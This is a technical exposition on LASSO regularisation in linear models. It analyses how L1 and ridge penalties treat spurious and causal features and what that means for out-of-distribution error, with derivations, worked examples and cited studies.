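# L1 regularisation (LASSO), spurious features and out-of-distribution generalisation in linear models

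## Causal features, spurious features and the LASSO

A linear model predicts an outcome by adding up input features, each multiplied by a weight. The LASSO chooses the weights from data by minimising the model's error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This usually sets many weights to exactly zero, so the model ignores those features. The LASSO's original purpose was to shorten a long list of candidate features.

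People often also hope that a model with few features will keep working when conditions change. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a model that might not. A neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, and so did the prevalence of the disease. At a fourth hospital, the token might predict something else, or nothing. In a linear model, one can work out exactly how a penalty on the weights affects a feature like the token.

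### The linear model and its penalties

Let y be the outcome and x the list of features. The outcome follows

y = βᵀx + ε,

where βᵀx is shorthand for β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … and ε is noise, meaning every influence on y that the data do not record. A causal feature is one on which the outcome depends directly, through a relation that stays the same when conditions change. There are k causal features, and β holds their true weights. The other m features have a true weight of zero. They are spurious if they predict the outcome in the training data but fail to predict it, or predict it differently, in the data the model meets later. Some papers call such a feature a shortcut.

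A fitted model has weights b, estimated from n observations. Its support is the set of features with non-zero weights. Unless an example sets other values, y and every feature have mean zero, so the model needs no constant term, and every feature has variance one in training. Without this scaling, a penalty would treat a length in feet differently from the same length in metres.

Ordinary least squares chooses b to minimise the mean squared error, the average of (y − bᵀx)² over the observations. The LASSO, or L1 penalty, minimises

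½ · mean (y − bᵀx)² + λ · (|b₁| + |b₂| + …).

The usual comparison is the ridge, or L2, penalty, which minimises

½ · mean (y − bᵀx)² + (λ/2) · (b₁² + b₂² + …).

The penalty strength is λ, and at λ = 0 both methods reduce to least squares. Scalings vary between works. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, minimise the total squared error plus θ times the sum of absolute weights, where θ equals 2nλ in the scaling above.

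The ridge penalty pushes a weight towards zero with a force proportional to the weight, so the push fades as the weight shrinks and the weight never reaches zero. The LASSO pushes with the same force, λ, whatever the weight's size, so a feature stays in the model only if moving its weight away from zero reduces the error at a rate greater than λ. Hesterberg and colleagues show the difference on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. As they relax a very strong penalty, all ten weights become non-zero at once under ridge, but one at a time under the LASSO.

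*Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the LASSO ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") as a compromise between subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection keeps or drops each feature outright, which makes its models easy to interpret, but a small change in the data can produce a very different set of features. Ridge regression is stable but keeps every feature. The immediate inspiration for the LASSO was Leo Breiman's non-negative garotte, which rescales the least-squares weights and so performs poorly when those weights are unreliable, as they are when features are highly correlated. On data from men awaiting prostate surgery, the LASSO kept three of eight clinical measures. Tibshirani wanted more accurate predictions and models that people can interpret. He measured accuracy on the same distribution that had produced the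 training data, and did not design the method to protect against a change in distribution.

### Four ways to predict without causing

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal and comes from coincidence or a third variable. Machine-learning researchers tend to use a more practical definition. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. This definition includes some features that the statistical one excludes. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) point out that a correlation between an outcome and its own effect is not strictly spurious, so they avoid the word. The practical definition is the useful one for prediction after conditions change, and a non-causal feature can become spurious in this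 sense in four ways.

The simplest cause of spurious correlation is chance. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon may happen to track air quality in a small sample, but the correlation will disappear in a new one. The correlation between two unrelated quantities in n observations is typically around 1/√n, or 0.1 for a hundred observations. The largest chance correlation is much bigger when there are many candidates, about one third for a thousand irrelevant features and a hundred observations. Hesterberg and colleagues give the same warning in terms of significance tests. The best of ten predictors unrelated to the outcome will appear significant in a standard test at the 5% level about 40% of the time. As n grows, chance correlations shrink towards zero, and so do the least-squares weights based on them. The 40% rate stays the same because the correlation needed for significance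 also falls.

A feature may also share a hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose someone predicts how bright the night is from cloud cover, which is causal, and tidal range, which is not. The moon drives both the tides and the moonlight. If its phase is missing from the data, its effect is part of both the noise ε and the tidal range, so the tidal range predicts brightness. Bell and Wang use this pair to show that a non-causal correlation can be stable and useful. It would stop being useful on a coast with hardly any tide, and nobody could detect this by collecting more data from the original coast. To see why, let the feature be s = u + v, where u is the hidden cause, which also forms part of ε, and v is unrelated to everything else. If u and v each have variance one half and s is uncorrelated with the other features, the least-squares weight on s converges to one half as n grows.

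The third route runs through the causal features. In a well-known benchmark of bird photographs, waterbirds mostly appear against water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) traces this to the bird's traits, which determine both its class and its habitat. The correlation between background and class therefore persists however much data is collected. If the model contains all the relevant traits, and the noise is unrelated to the background, least squares with unlimited data still gives the background a weight of exactly zero, because the background adds no information once the traits are known. A penalty can make that weight nonzero, because shrinking the weights on the traits leaves part of the outcome unexplained, and the background correlates with that part.

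Finally, a feature may be an effect of the outcome. Open umbrellas predict rainfall very well, and more data will not weaken the link. Arjovsky and colleagues give a minimal example, with features on their original scale. A cause x₁ has variance σ², the outcome is x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect x₂ is the outcome plus noise of variance one. With unlimited data, least squares gives the cause a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and the effect a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). For σ² = 10, the cause gets a weight of 0.09, although its true weight is one, and the effect gets 0.91. The effect gets most of the weight because it tracks the outcome with less noise than the cause does.

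Biased data collection can make a spurious feature correlate with the label, and the correlation persists as the sample grows. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, treat selection as a separate mechanism, alongside common causes and effects of the label. In a linear model, selection appears as a correlation between the spurious feature and either the causal features or the noise. If an archive contains cows mainly in pastures, adding photographs from the same archive will not remove the correlation between cows and pastures.

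The population limit is the solution with unlimited training data. It is useful for testing the LASSO because chance correlations disappear, while the other three kinds remain.

### What a broken link costs

A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. Test data from a shifted distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Ryan Tibshirani (2024) distinguish covariate shift, where the distribution of the features changes but their relation to the outcome does not, from regression shift, where that relation changes. Spurious features can lead to either. If the water background correlates only with the bird's traits, photographing the birds elsewhere is a covariate shift, and the best weights stay the same. If people stop carrying umbrellas, that is a regression shift, and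 the best weights change.

Now take a test distribution in which the spurious links to the outcome are broken. The outcome still follows y = βᵀx + ε with the same β, but ε is uncorrelated with every feature. Let Σ' be the covariance matrix of the features at test, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances off it, and let all means stay at zero. The model's error on a single case is

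y − bᵀx = ε − (b − β)ᵀx.

Square this and take the average. The cross term, −2(b − β)ᵀE[xε], is zero because noise and features are uncorrelated. What remains is the variance of ε plus a quadratic expression in b − β. A model with the true causal weights would incur only the variance of ε, so the excess OOD error, the amount by which the fitted model does worse than the causal one, is

(b − β)ᵀ Σ' (b − β).

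Patil and colleagues arrive at the same quadratic form for the error caused by a difference between the best training weights and the best test weights. The error formula in the original LASSO paper also has this form, with the training covariance in place of Σ'.

Write b_c and b_s for the weights on causal and spurious features. If the two groups are uncorrelated at test, the excess error splits in two:

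(b_c − β_c)ᵀ Σ'_c (b_c − β_c) + b_sᵀ Σ'_s b_s.

The first part is the error from weight lost from causal features, and the second is the error from weight left on spurious ones. When all features are uncorrelated and have variance one, the total is the sum of the squared shortfalls in the causal weights and the squared spurious weights.

If σ² = 10, the effect has variance 21. Suppose it keeps that variance at test but loses its connection to the outcome and the cause. The weight on the cause is too small by 10/11, and the cause has variance 10, so this adds 8.3 to the test error. The weight of 10/11 on the effect adds another 17.4. The total test error is then 35.6, against 10 for the causal weights. The same model had a training error of 0.9, also against 10, so anyone choosing between the two on training data would have chosen the wrong one by a wide margin.

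If causal and spurious features are still correlated at test, the excess error has a further term, 2(b_c − β_c)ᵀ Σ'_cs b_s, where Σ'_cs holds the covariances between the two groups. This term can be negative, because weight on a spurious feature may compensate for missing weight on a causal one. Suppose there is one feature of each kind, both with variance one, the true causal weight is 1, and the fit gives each feature a weight of ½. The excess error is then ½(1 − ρ'), where ρ' is their correlation at test, which cannot be determined from the training data. The excess error is 0.05 if ρ' is 0.9, 0.5 if ρ' is 0, and 0.95 if ρ' is −0.9. The error can also grow if a feature's correlation with the noise ε reverses at test instead of disappearing, because the cross term in the derivation is then no longer zero and adds to the loss.

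Raising λ generally shrinks both the spurious and the causal weights, until every weight is zero. The excess error is then βᵀΣ'β, which is all the variance that the causal features could have explained. Whether some intermediate λ gives a lower error than least squares depends on which weights shrink first.

### The hope and the objection

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) argue in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* for preferring hypotheses that depend on few features. They prove that, given enough training samples, a sparse hypothesis that fits them will generalise to a new distribution if the two distributions match on the features that the hypothesis and the true rule use. The distributions may differ arbitrarily on all other features. For example, suppose a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on images that all have a red pixel in the top-left corner. A rule that ignores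 the pixel is unaffected when the pixel turns yellow. Similarly, in the excess-error formula for linear models, changes to a feature don't affect the error if b and β are both zero for that feature.

This protects a model against changes in features it has dropped, but it does not determine which features the LASSO will drop. The LASSO objective depends on the training data only through the variances and covariances of the features and the outcome. Suppose a feature and an outcome have a correlation of 0.6. The LASSO weight is the same whether the feature causes the outcome or the outcome causes the feature, although the weight ought to be kept in the first case and removed in the second. Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that the two directions are indistinguishable from the outset in their own model. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation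 Work As Intended?*, argue that a penalty cannot separate a shortcut from a causal feature that nobody has yet identified as causal, and that if the two are perfectly correlated, the LASSO may put the entire weight on the shortcut. The objection also applies to any other method that fits a model by training error. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe such fitting as relying on all informative features, including the unreliable ones.

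Under the irrepresentable condition, which limits the correlations between features, the LASSO gives zero weight to features outside the true model. This result assumes that the noise is unrelated to the features, which is false if a hidden variable causes both a feature and the outcome, or if the outcome causes a feature.

The number of spurious features is also a poor measure of the risk. Ten uncorrelated spurious features of variance one, each with a weight of 0.1, together add 0.1 to the excess error. A single such feature with a weight of 1 adds 1, although the sum of absolute weights is the same.

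The L1 penalty selects features by predictive strength. When features are uncorrelated, it soft-thresholds the least-squares weights, moving each the same distance towards zero and setting it to zero if it would cross, so the weakest predictors are removed first. It can therefore remove the spurious features and keep the causal ones only if the spurious features are weaker predictors. Features that correlate with the target by chance usually are weaker in a large sample, but open umbrellas predict rain at least as well as its causes do.

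## The exact solution when features are uncorrelated

When the features are uncorrelated in the training data, the LASSO problem splits into a separate problem for each feature, and each has a short exact solution. Real features are almost never uncorrelated, as Larsson and Wallin (2025) acknowledge when they make the same assumption in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*. This case is still the best place to start, because the excess OOD error depends on only a few numbers and any harm the LASSO does comes from the penalty alone.

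### One weight at a time

Take a feature with standard deviation d, variance d² and covariance c with the outcome. Its least-squares weight is c/d². Multiplying out the squared error in the LASSO objective produces products of pairs of weights, but each product comes with the covariance between two features, which is zero. What remains for this feature's weight b is

½d²b² − cb + λ|b|.

The first two terms form a parabola with its lowest point at c/d², and the third is a V with its corner at zero. For positive b, the slope of the sum is d²b − c + λ. Setting this to zero gives b = (c − λ)/d², which is positive only if c is greater than λ. For negative b, the same steps give b = (c + λ)/d², which is negative only if c is less than −λ.

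At b = 0 the V has no single slope. Its slope is −λ on the left and +λ on the right, and every value in between is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a line that touches the corner and never rises above the V. A convex function has its minimum wherever zero is one of its subgradients. At b = 0, the subgradients of the whole expression run from −c − λ to −c + λ, and this range contains zero exactly when |c| ≤ λ. The three results combine into one formula:

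b = sign(c) · max(|c| − λ, 0) / d².

Each LASSO coefficient is the feature's covariance with the outcome, soft-thresholded by λ and then divided by the feature's variance. Larsson and Wallin give the same formula with nλ in place of λ, because their objective uses the total squared error instead of the mean.

The ridge penalty replaces the V with a second parabola, so its slope is defined everywhere, and the solution is

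b = c / (d² + λ).

Suppose two features have variance one and least-squares weights of 1 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the LASSO gives them weights of 0.9 and 0, and ridge gives them 0.91 and 0.091. Raising the ridge penalty shrinks both weights but keeps their ratio at ten to one. If the feature with the smaller weight is spurious, ridge can halve that weight only by halving the causal feature's weight too. The LASSO subtracts the same amount from both weights, which removes a much larger share of the smaller one. Hesterberg and colleagues consider this an advantage for the most valuable features, which the LASSO shrinks less. At equal λ and variance one, ridge shrinks any weight above 1 + λ more than the LASSO does.

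### Causal features that barely vary in training

The LASSO deletes a raw feature if its covariance with the outcome is below λ. This covariance is the feature's least-squares weight times its variance, d², so the cut-off for the weight is λ/d². Standardising, which divides the feature by its standard deviation d, changes this cut-off to λ/d, which still rises as the feature varies less.

Suppose a hospital gives nearly all its patients the same dose of a drug. The dose has a true weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. LASSO drops it from the model if λ is at least 0.01 on the raw scale, or at least 0.1 after standardising. Dropping it adds only 0.01 to the training error, because the dose explains little of the variation there. At a second hospital, where the dose has a standard deviation of 1, the same omission adds 1 to the error, a hundred times as much. The added error grows with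 the variance of the dose in the test data, but whether LASSO drops the dose depends on its variance in the training data.

Pathak and Ma (2024), in *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso*, study this situation as a form of covariate shift, with features that vary little in the source data and fully in the target data. They derive the λ/d² cut-off for two groups of features with different variances, and use it to construct problems on which the LASSO does badly at every λ. As a remedy, they propose soft-thresholding the least-squares weights directly, which makes the cut-off the same for every feature.

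The same problem affects yes-or-no features that almost always take the same value. A feature that equals one in a share q of cases has variance q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 50% and 0.0099 when q is 99%. Without scaling, the cut-off on the weight is 4λ for the first feature and 101λ for the second. Standardising narrows the gap, with cut-offs of 2λ and 10λ. Larsson and Wallin simulated 500 observations of 1,000 yes-or-no features. Twenty of the features had a true weight of 1, with q rising from 50% to 99% across them. Without scaling, the LASSO consistently gave the feature at 99% a weight of zero.

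Dividing each feature by its variance gives them all the same cut-off, λ, but makes selection more sensitive to noise. Larsson and Wallin prove that under this scaling, the probability that the LASSO selects a feature approaches 1 as the feature becomes nearly constant, whatever its true weight. The LASSO will therefore select rare irrelevant features as well as rare causal ones. The choice of scaling also matters on real data. On the triazines dataset, the five features with the largest weights after standardising all got a weight of zero when Larsson and Wallin instead divided each feature by its largest absolute value.

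### Spurious features with hidden causes

From here on, every feature has variance one in both training and test, so its least-squares weight equals its covariance c with the outcome. There are k causal features. As in the tidal-range example, each of the m spurious features is a sum s = u + v of a hidden cause u and an unrelated part v, each with variance one half. If the noise ε contains the term 2wu, the feature's covariance with the outcome, and therefore its least-squares weight, is 2w · ½ = w. Every spurious feature has its own hidden cause, which keeps the features uncorrelated. At test, the hidden causes still affect the outcome but no longer affect the features.

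Least squares gets every causal weight right and leaves w on each spurious feature, so its excess OOD error is mw². The LASSO takes λ from every weight. As long as λ is at most w and every causal weight is above λ, its excess error is

kλ² + m(w − λ)².

At λ = 0, a small increase in the penalty reduces the error from the spurious weights at a rate of 2mw, while the cost to the causal weights starts at zero and grows with the square of λ. Some shrinkage therefore always helps in this setting. Setting the derivative, 2kλ − 2m(w − λ), to zero gives the best penalty,

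λ = mw/(k + m),

and substituting this into the error gives

mw² · k/(k + m).

With the best λ, the LASSO's error is therefore the least-squares error multiplied by the fraction of features that are causal. With two causal features and a hundred spurious ones, this fraction is 2%. With equal numbers of each it is 50%, and with a hundred causal features and one spurious feature it is 99%. The causal features' weights do not affect the result, provided that each is above the best λ.

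The best λ is always smaller than w, so every spurious feature stays in the model with a weight of kw/(k + m). Deleting them all requires λ = w and gives an error of kw², which is lower than the least-squares error only if there are fewer causal features than spurious ones. The LASSO's gain in this setting comes from shrinking all weights by the same amount, and setting the spurious ones to exactly zero shrinks them slightly too much.

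This gain does not appear on the training distribution. With unlimited data, the training error is lowest at λ = 0, because the spurious features help to predict there. The best λ out of distribution depends on k, m and w, which cannot be determined from the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly reports that, in ridge regression, learning a spurious correlation can lower the loss on the training distribution but not on test data in which the core and spurious features are independent.

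### Three cases

Ridge multiplies every weight by the same factor, a = 1/(1 + λ). If B is the sum of the squared causal weights and W = mw² is the sum of the squared spurious weights, the excess error is (1 − a)²B + a²W. This is smallest at a = B/(B + W), where it equals BW/(B + W). The table below uses the best penalty for each method.

| Causal weights | Spurious weights | Least squares | Ridge | LASSO |
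|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 1 | 100 of 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 1 | 1 of 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 100 of 0.1 | 1 of 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

With a hundred weak spurious features, the best LASSO penalty is 0.098, which lowers the two causal weights to 0.902 and the spurious ones to 0.002. The best ridge penalty multiplies every weight by two thirds, which lowers the causal weights to 0.667 and the spurious ones to 0.067. The LASSO beats least squares for any λ up to about 0.7, so it helps even when λ is poorly chosen.

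That lead depends on the causal features varying enough in training. If one of the two had a standard deviation of 0.1 in training and 1 at test, its weight after standardising would be 0.1, and a λ of 0.098 would remove nearly all of it. The excess error would rise from 0.02 to 0.97, almost as high as for least squares.

With a single spurious feature of weight 0.9, the best λ is 0.3, which leaves the causal features at 0.7 and the spurious one at 0.6. The LASSO and ridge perform almost equally well because all three weights are of similar size, and subtracting a constant from similar numbers has much the same effect as multiplying them by a constant. When λ is above 0.6, the LASSO is worse than least squares. At 0.9, where the spurious feature drops out, the excess error is 1.62, twice that of least squares.

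The order reverses with a hundred weak causal features and one strong spurious feature. The best λ is about 0.01, because a larger λ adds more error by shrinking the causal weights than it removes by shrinking the spurious one. At λ = 0.1, the LASSO sets every causal weight to zero and leaves the spurious weight at 0.9, for an error of 1.81, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts the mean. Ridge halves all the weights and has an error of 0.50.

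Comparing mw² · k/(k + m) with BW/(B + W) shows that the LASSO beats ridge exactly when w² is less than B/k, the average squared causal weight. This again assumes that every causal weight is above the LASSO's best λ. The number of spurious features cancels out, so whether the LASSO beats ridge depends on how strong a typical spurious feature is compared with a typical causal one. The numbers of causal and spurious features determine how much the LASSO improves on least squares. The LASSO helps most when there are many weak spurious features and a few strong causal ones.

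Tibshirani found the same ordering in simulations without any distribution shift. With eight features, of which one had a weight of 5 and the rest zero, the median error was 0.89 for the LASSO (tuned by cross-validation), 2.89 for least squares and 3.53 for ridge. When all eight had a weight of 0.85, the median error was 2.30 for ridge, 5.30 for the LASSO and 6.50 for least squares. His features were correlated and each sample had only 20 observations, so the unwanted part of each weight was sampling noise. Like many weak spurious signals, sampling noise affects every weight a little, and the LASSO can remove it with little loss of real signal if that signal is concentrated in a few large weights.

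Hidden causes produce many weak spurious weights when each cause affects many features. Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, write the training weights as a sparse causal vector plus a perturbation due to hidden causes. If each hidden cause affects many of the p features, the squared perturbations sum to order 1/p, so each perturbation is tiny. If a hidden cause affects only one feature, that feature's perturbation is large, and no method can separate it from a causal weight. The formulas above don't cover the case with tiny perturbations, because a hidden cause that affects many features also correlates them. Ćevid and colleagues consider the plain LASSO inadequate in that case, and they first damp the directions in which the features vary together most.

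Whether the small weights are worth keeping depends on the test distribution. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals*, consider a signal made up of a few large weights and many small ones. The training data have this form when there are two causal weights of 1 and a hundred spurious weights of 0.1. Their method, lava, splits each weight into two parts, puts an L1 penalty on one and an L2 penalty on the other, and predicts with the sum. With the best penalties, its prediction risk is never above that of the LASSO or ridge. But this result is about recovering the whole signal, which is a mistake when the small weights are spurious. Ćevid and colleagues also analyse lava, but use it to estimate only the sparse part.

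### Refitting on the selected features

Much of the LASSO's error in these cases comes from shrinking causal weights that it correctly kept. A common fix is to use the LASSO only to choose the features, then fit ordinary least squares to them. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that, with uncorrelated features, this is hard thresholding, which returns every selected weight to its least-squares value and leaves the others at zero.

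With two causal weights of 1 and a hundred spurious weights of 0.1, any λ from 0.1 up to just below 1 selects only the two causal features, and refitting gives an excess error of zero. If a single spurious weight of 0.9 replaces the hundred, the error is zero only for λ from 0.9 up to just below 1. Just below 0.9, the model also selects the spurious feature, refitting restores its full weight, and the error jumps to 0.81. At 1, the model selects no features and the error is 2. With a hundred causal weights of 0.1 and one spurious weight of 1, refitting increases the error. Any λ from 0.1 up to just below 1 selects only the spurious feature, and least squares then restores its weight to 1. The excess error is 2, twice what it would be without feature selection.

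Refitting therefore amplifies whatever the selection step got right or wrong. *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2013) proves that the refitted estimate approaches the truth at least as fast as the LASSO, with less bias. This holds even if the LASSO misses some relevant features, because those it misses have relatively small weights. If the selection is perfect, refitting matches an oracle estimator, which uses the right features from the start. In simulations with 100 observations and 500 features, five of them relevant, refitting clearly beat the LASSO when the relevant features were of intermediate strength. However, the oracle's target is the best sparse description of the training distribution. That description includes a strong spurious feature with a hidden cause, so keeping such a feature counts as a success under the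 theorem.

*A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) also describes an indirect drawback of shrinkage. The LASSO biases large weights by about λ, so tuning λ for accurate prediction selects a low value, which lets irrelevant features into the model. Refitting removes the bias but makes the model change abruptly when a weight crosses the threshold, as it does at 0.9 above. Fan and Lv prefer penalties that stop shrinking large weights. One of these, SCAD, penalises weights up to λ at the same rate as the LASSO, then at a decreasing rate that usually reaches zero at 3.7λ. At λ = 0.1, it would delete the hundred spurious weights of 0.1 and leave the two causal weights of 1 unchanged, without refitting. It would also delete a hundred causal weights of 0.1 because, like the LASSO, it selects weights by size.

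### Removing chance correlations

Everything so far has assumed unlimited data. In a finite sample, the chance covariance between the outcome and an unrelated feature of variance one scatters around zero with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The probability that a normal variable lands more than t standard deviations from its mean is at most exp(−t²/2). Among p irrelevant features, the expected number beyond that distance is then at most p · exp(−t²/2), which falls to one at t = √(2 log p), with log the natural logarithm. A penalty of

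λ = σ√(2 log p / n)

therefore removes nearly all chance correlations. For a thousand irrelevant features, a hundred observations and σ = 1, this is 0.37, and on average only 0.2 of the thousand features get past it. Belloni and Chernozhukov derive their penalty from the same principle, that λ should be just large enough to dominate the noise. The usual version, in the scaling used here, is slightly more than σ√(2 log(p/α)/n), where α is the accepted probability of failure. With α at 5%, the example's penalty rises to about 0.45.

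Tibshirani cites a result by David Donoho and Iain Johnstone that compares this threshold with an ideal selector, which keeps exactly the features whose true weights are larger than the noise in their estimates. Hard thresholding at this level has an error at most about 2 log p + 1 times the ideal, and soft thresholding achieves the same rate. For a thousand features the factor is about 15, which is modest given that thresholding doesn't use the true weights.

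The result requires features that are uncorrelated within the sample, which is impossible when there are more features than observations. Fan and Lv simulated 1,000 or more independent features with 50 observations and found that a handful of unrelated features could closely approximate any given one. An irrelevant feature can then take the place of a causal one by chance.

A penalty set at the noise level shrinks as the sample grows, at the same rate as chance correlations, but the covariance due to a hidden cause does not shrink. The next table again uses two causal weights of 1, with a hundred other features, a least-squares residual with standard deviation σ = 1, and a penalty of λ = σ√(2 log p / n) on all p = 102 features. It gives the LASSO's expected excess OOD error, including sampling noise, when the hundred features are irrelevant and when hidden causes give each of them a weight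 of 0.1.

| Observations | λ | Irrelevant features | Features with hidden causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.82 |

More data bring the LASSO ever closer to the causal model when the extra features are irrelevant, but make it worse when there are hidden causes. At a thousand observations, λ happens to be about as large as the spurious weights, so the LASSO removes nearly half of them and makes the rest much smaller. At a hundred thousand, λ is a tenth of their size, and the error is approaching the least-squares value of 1.0.

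## The exact solution when spurious and causal features are correlated

When features are correlated, the weight on each depends on the weights on the others. As in the waterbird example, shrinking the causal weights can give a nonzero weight to a spurious feature that would have zero weight under least squares. Whether this happens depends on how the spurious feature correlates with the causal features and with the noise.

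### When a feature enters the model

Let Σ be the training covariance matrix of the features and c the list of their covariances with the outcome. For weights b, the residual y − bᵀx has covariances c − Σb with the features. Moving one weight slightly in the direction that reduces the LASSO's error term lowers that term at a rate equal to the size of the feature's covariance with the residual, while the penalty changes at the rate λ. If a feature has a nonzero weight, the two rates must balance, so its covariance with the residual has size λ and the same sign as the weight. If a feature has zero weight, the covariance must lie between −λ and λ, because otherwise adding the feature would lower the total. The objective is convex, so any weights that meet both conditions are a solution.

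If the support and the signs of the weights are known, the first condition becomes a set of linear equations, and the solution is

b = Σ⁻¹(c − λ · signs).

Here b, c and Σ include only the entries for features in the support, and "signs" is a list of +1s and −1s. A guess at the support and signs is right if the resulting weights have those signs and every omitted feature meets the second condition. With uncorrelated features of variance one, the formula reduces to soft-thresholding. With two features of variance one, correlation ρ and positive weights, the formula subtracts λ/(1 + ρ) from each least-squares weight.

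### The irrepresentable condition

Suppose the noise is uncorrelated with every feature, and guess that the LASSO keeps exactly the causal features. By the first condition, each causal feature has a covariance of λ · sign(βᵢ) with the residual. Now regress one spurious feature on the causal features, with unlimited data, and let δ₁, …, δₖ be the weights. The spurious feature equals δ₁x₁ + … + δₖxₖ plus a remainder that is unrelated to the causal features and the noise. Its covariance with the residual is therefore

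λ · (δ₁ · sign(β₁) + … + δₖ · sign(βₖ)).

The guess is right only if this lies between −λ and λ. The penalty strength cancels, which leaves

|δ₁ · sign(β₁) + … + δₖ · sign(βₖ)| ≤ 1.

With a strict inequality, this is the irrepresentable condition. Zhao and Yu (2006) gave it that name in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* because the causal features must not be able to "represent" a spurious one with a total weight of one or more. They prove that, for a fixed set of features, if the sum stays below 1 by some margin for every spurious feature, the LASSO with a penalty that depends only on the sample size finds the right support and signs with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate. If the sum exceeds 1 for even one spurious feature, the probability does not approach 1, even with the best λ chosen for each sample in hindsight.

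Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, independently found the same condition, which they called neighbourhood stability. They used the LASSO to predict each variable in a network from all the others. They also showed why the condition is hard to avoid. In the population limit, if some positive penalty, however small, leaves the support the same as with no penalty, the sum cannot exceed 1.

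The condition only prevents LASSO from selecting spurious features. Gauraha and Parui (2016) note in *Constraints and Conditions* that the causal weights must also be large enough to survive the shrinkage. Correlations among the spurious features don't affect the condition, so in the population limit a hundred copies of a harmless feature are as harmless as one. The signs of the causal weights do matter, because a spurious feature that rises equally with one cause that increases the outcome and another that decreases it has a sum of zero.

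The spurious feature may also be correlated with the noise, either through a hidden cause or because it is an effect of the outcome. If its covariance with the noise is g, then g is added to its covariance with the residual. When the causal features are unrelated to the noise, the spurious feature stays out of the model only if |λD + g| ≤ λ, where D is the sum above. For positive g and D between 0 and 1, the penalty λ must be at least g/(1 − D).

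### A stand-in for one causal feature

Suppose a causal feature has a true weight of 1, and a spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it and no other link to the outcome. Both have variance 1. Least squares with unlimited data gives them weights of 1 and 0. The only δ is 0.9, so Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition holds. With λ = 0.1, the LASSO gives them weights of 0.9 and 0. The residual then has a covariance of 0.1 with the causal feature and 0.09 with the spurious one. Because 0.09 is below λ, the spurious feature stays out of the model. It stays out at every λ, because its covariance with the residual is always nine tenths of the causal feature's, which never exceeds λ. More generally, the condition holds whenever there is a single causal feature and no spurious feature correlates perfectly with it.

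Ridge regression solves b = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix. At the same λ it gives weights of 0.725 and 0.225, so it raises a spurious weight that least squares sets to zero. Squaring makes two moderate weights cheaper than one large one, and a stand-in with a correlation of 0.9 can carry part of the load at little cost to the fit. For a correlation of ρ, the spurious weight is

λρ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²).

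In this example it rises from zero to a peak of 0.31 at λ = 0.44, where the causal weight has fallen to a half.

If the two features are uncorrelated at test time, the excess OOD error is 0.01 for the LASSO and 0.13 for ridge. On the training distribution the figures are 0.010 and 0.015, so the two models' errors hardly differ there.

This success depends on the stand-in being uncorrelated with the noise. Suppose they have a small covariance of 0.1. A penalty of λ = 0.1 would remove the stand-in if it were uncorrelated with the causal feature. With a correlation of 0.9, the required penalty is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which removes the causal feature as well. At any smaller λ, the LASSO gives both features the same weight, (1 − λ)/1.9, so a weak hidden cause that would hardly matter by itself moves half of the causal weight onto the stand-in.

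### Choosing between near-identical features

In a finite sample, the spurious feature is also correlated with the noise by chance. As λ falls from a high value, the feature with the larger sample covariance with the outcome enters first. If the causal feature has a true weight of 1 and its correlation with the spurious feature is ρ, its covariance is larger by 1 − ρ on average. Noise with variance 1 typically shifts this difference by about √(2(1 − ρ)/n). With 100 observations, the spurious feature enters first in about 1% of samples when ρ is 0.9, 24% when it is 0.99 and 41% when it is 0.999. More data make the causal feature more likely to enter first, but the number of observations needed to reach a given probability grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ).

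Statisticians had long observed that the LASSO keeps one member of a highly correlated group and drops the rest. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first proof. In their model, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and, more weakly, on a directly observed feature. The hidden variable has two equally noisy measurements, whose noise shrinks at a set rate as the sample grows. With high probability, one of the two measurements enters the model first, each being equally likely, and the weaker feature enters next. The second measurement enters later because the first already explains nearly everything it could add.

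The choice between the two features hardly affects prediction on the training distribution, but it matters a great deal after a shift if one feature is the cause and the other is a copy that loses its connection to the cause. If we ignore shrinkage, putting all the weight on the cause gives an excess error of 0 and putting it all on the copy gives 2, so the average is 1 if each is equally likely. Splitting the weight equally, as ridge does for identical features, gives 0.5 every time.

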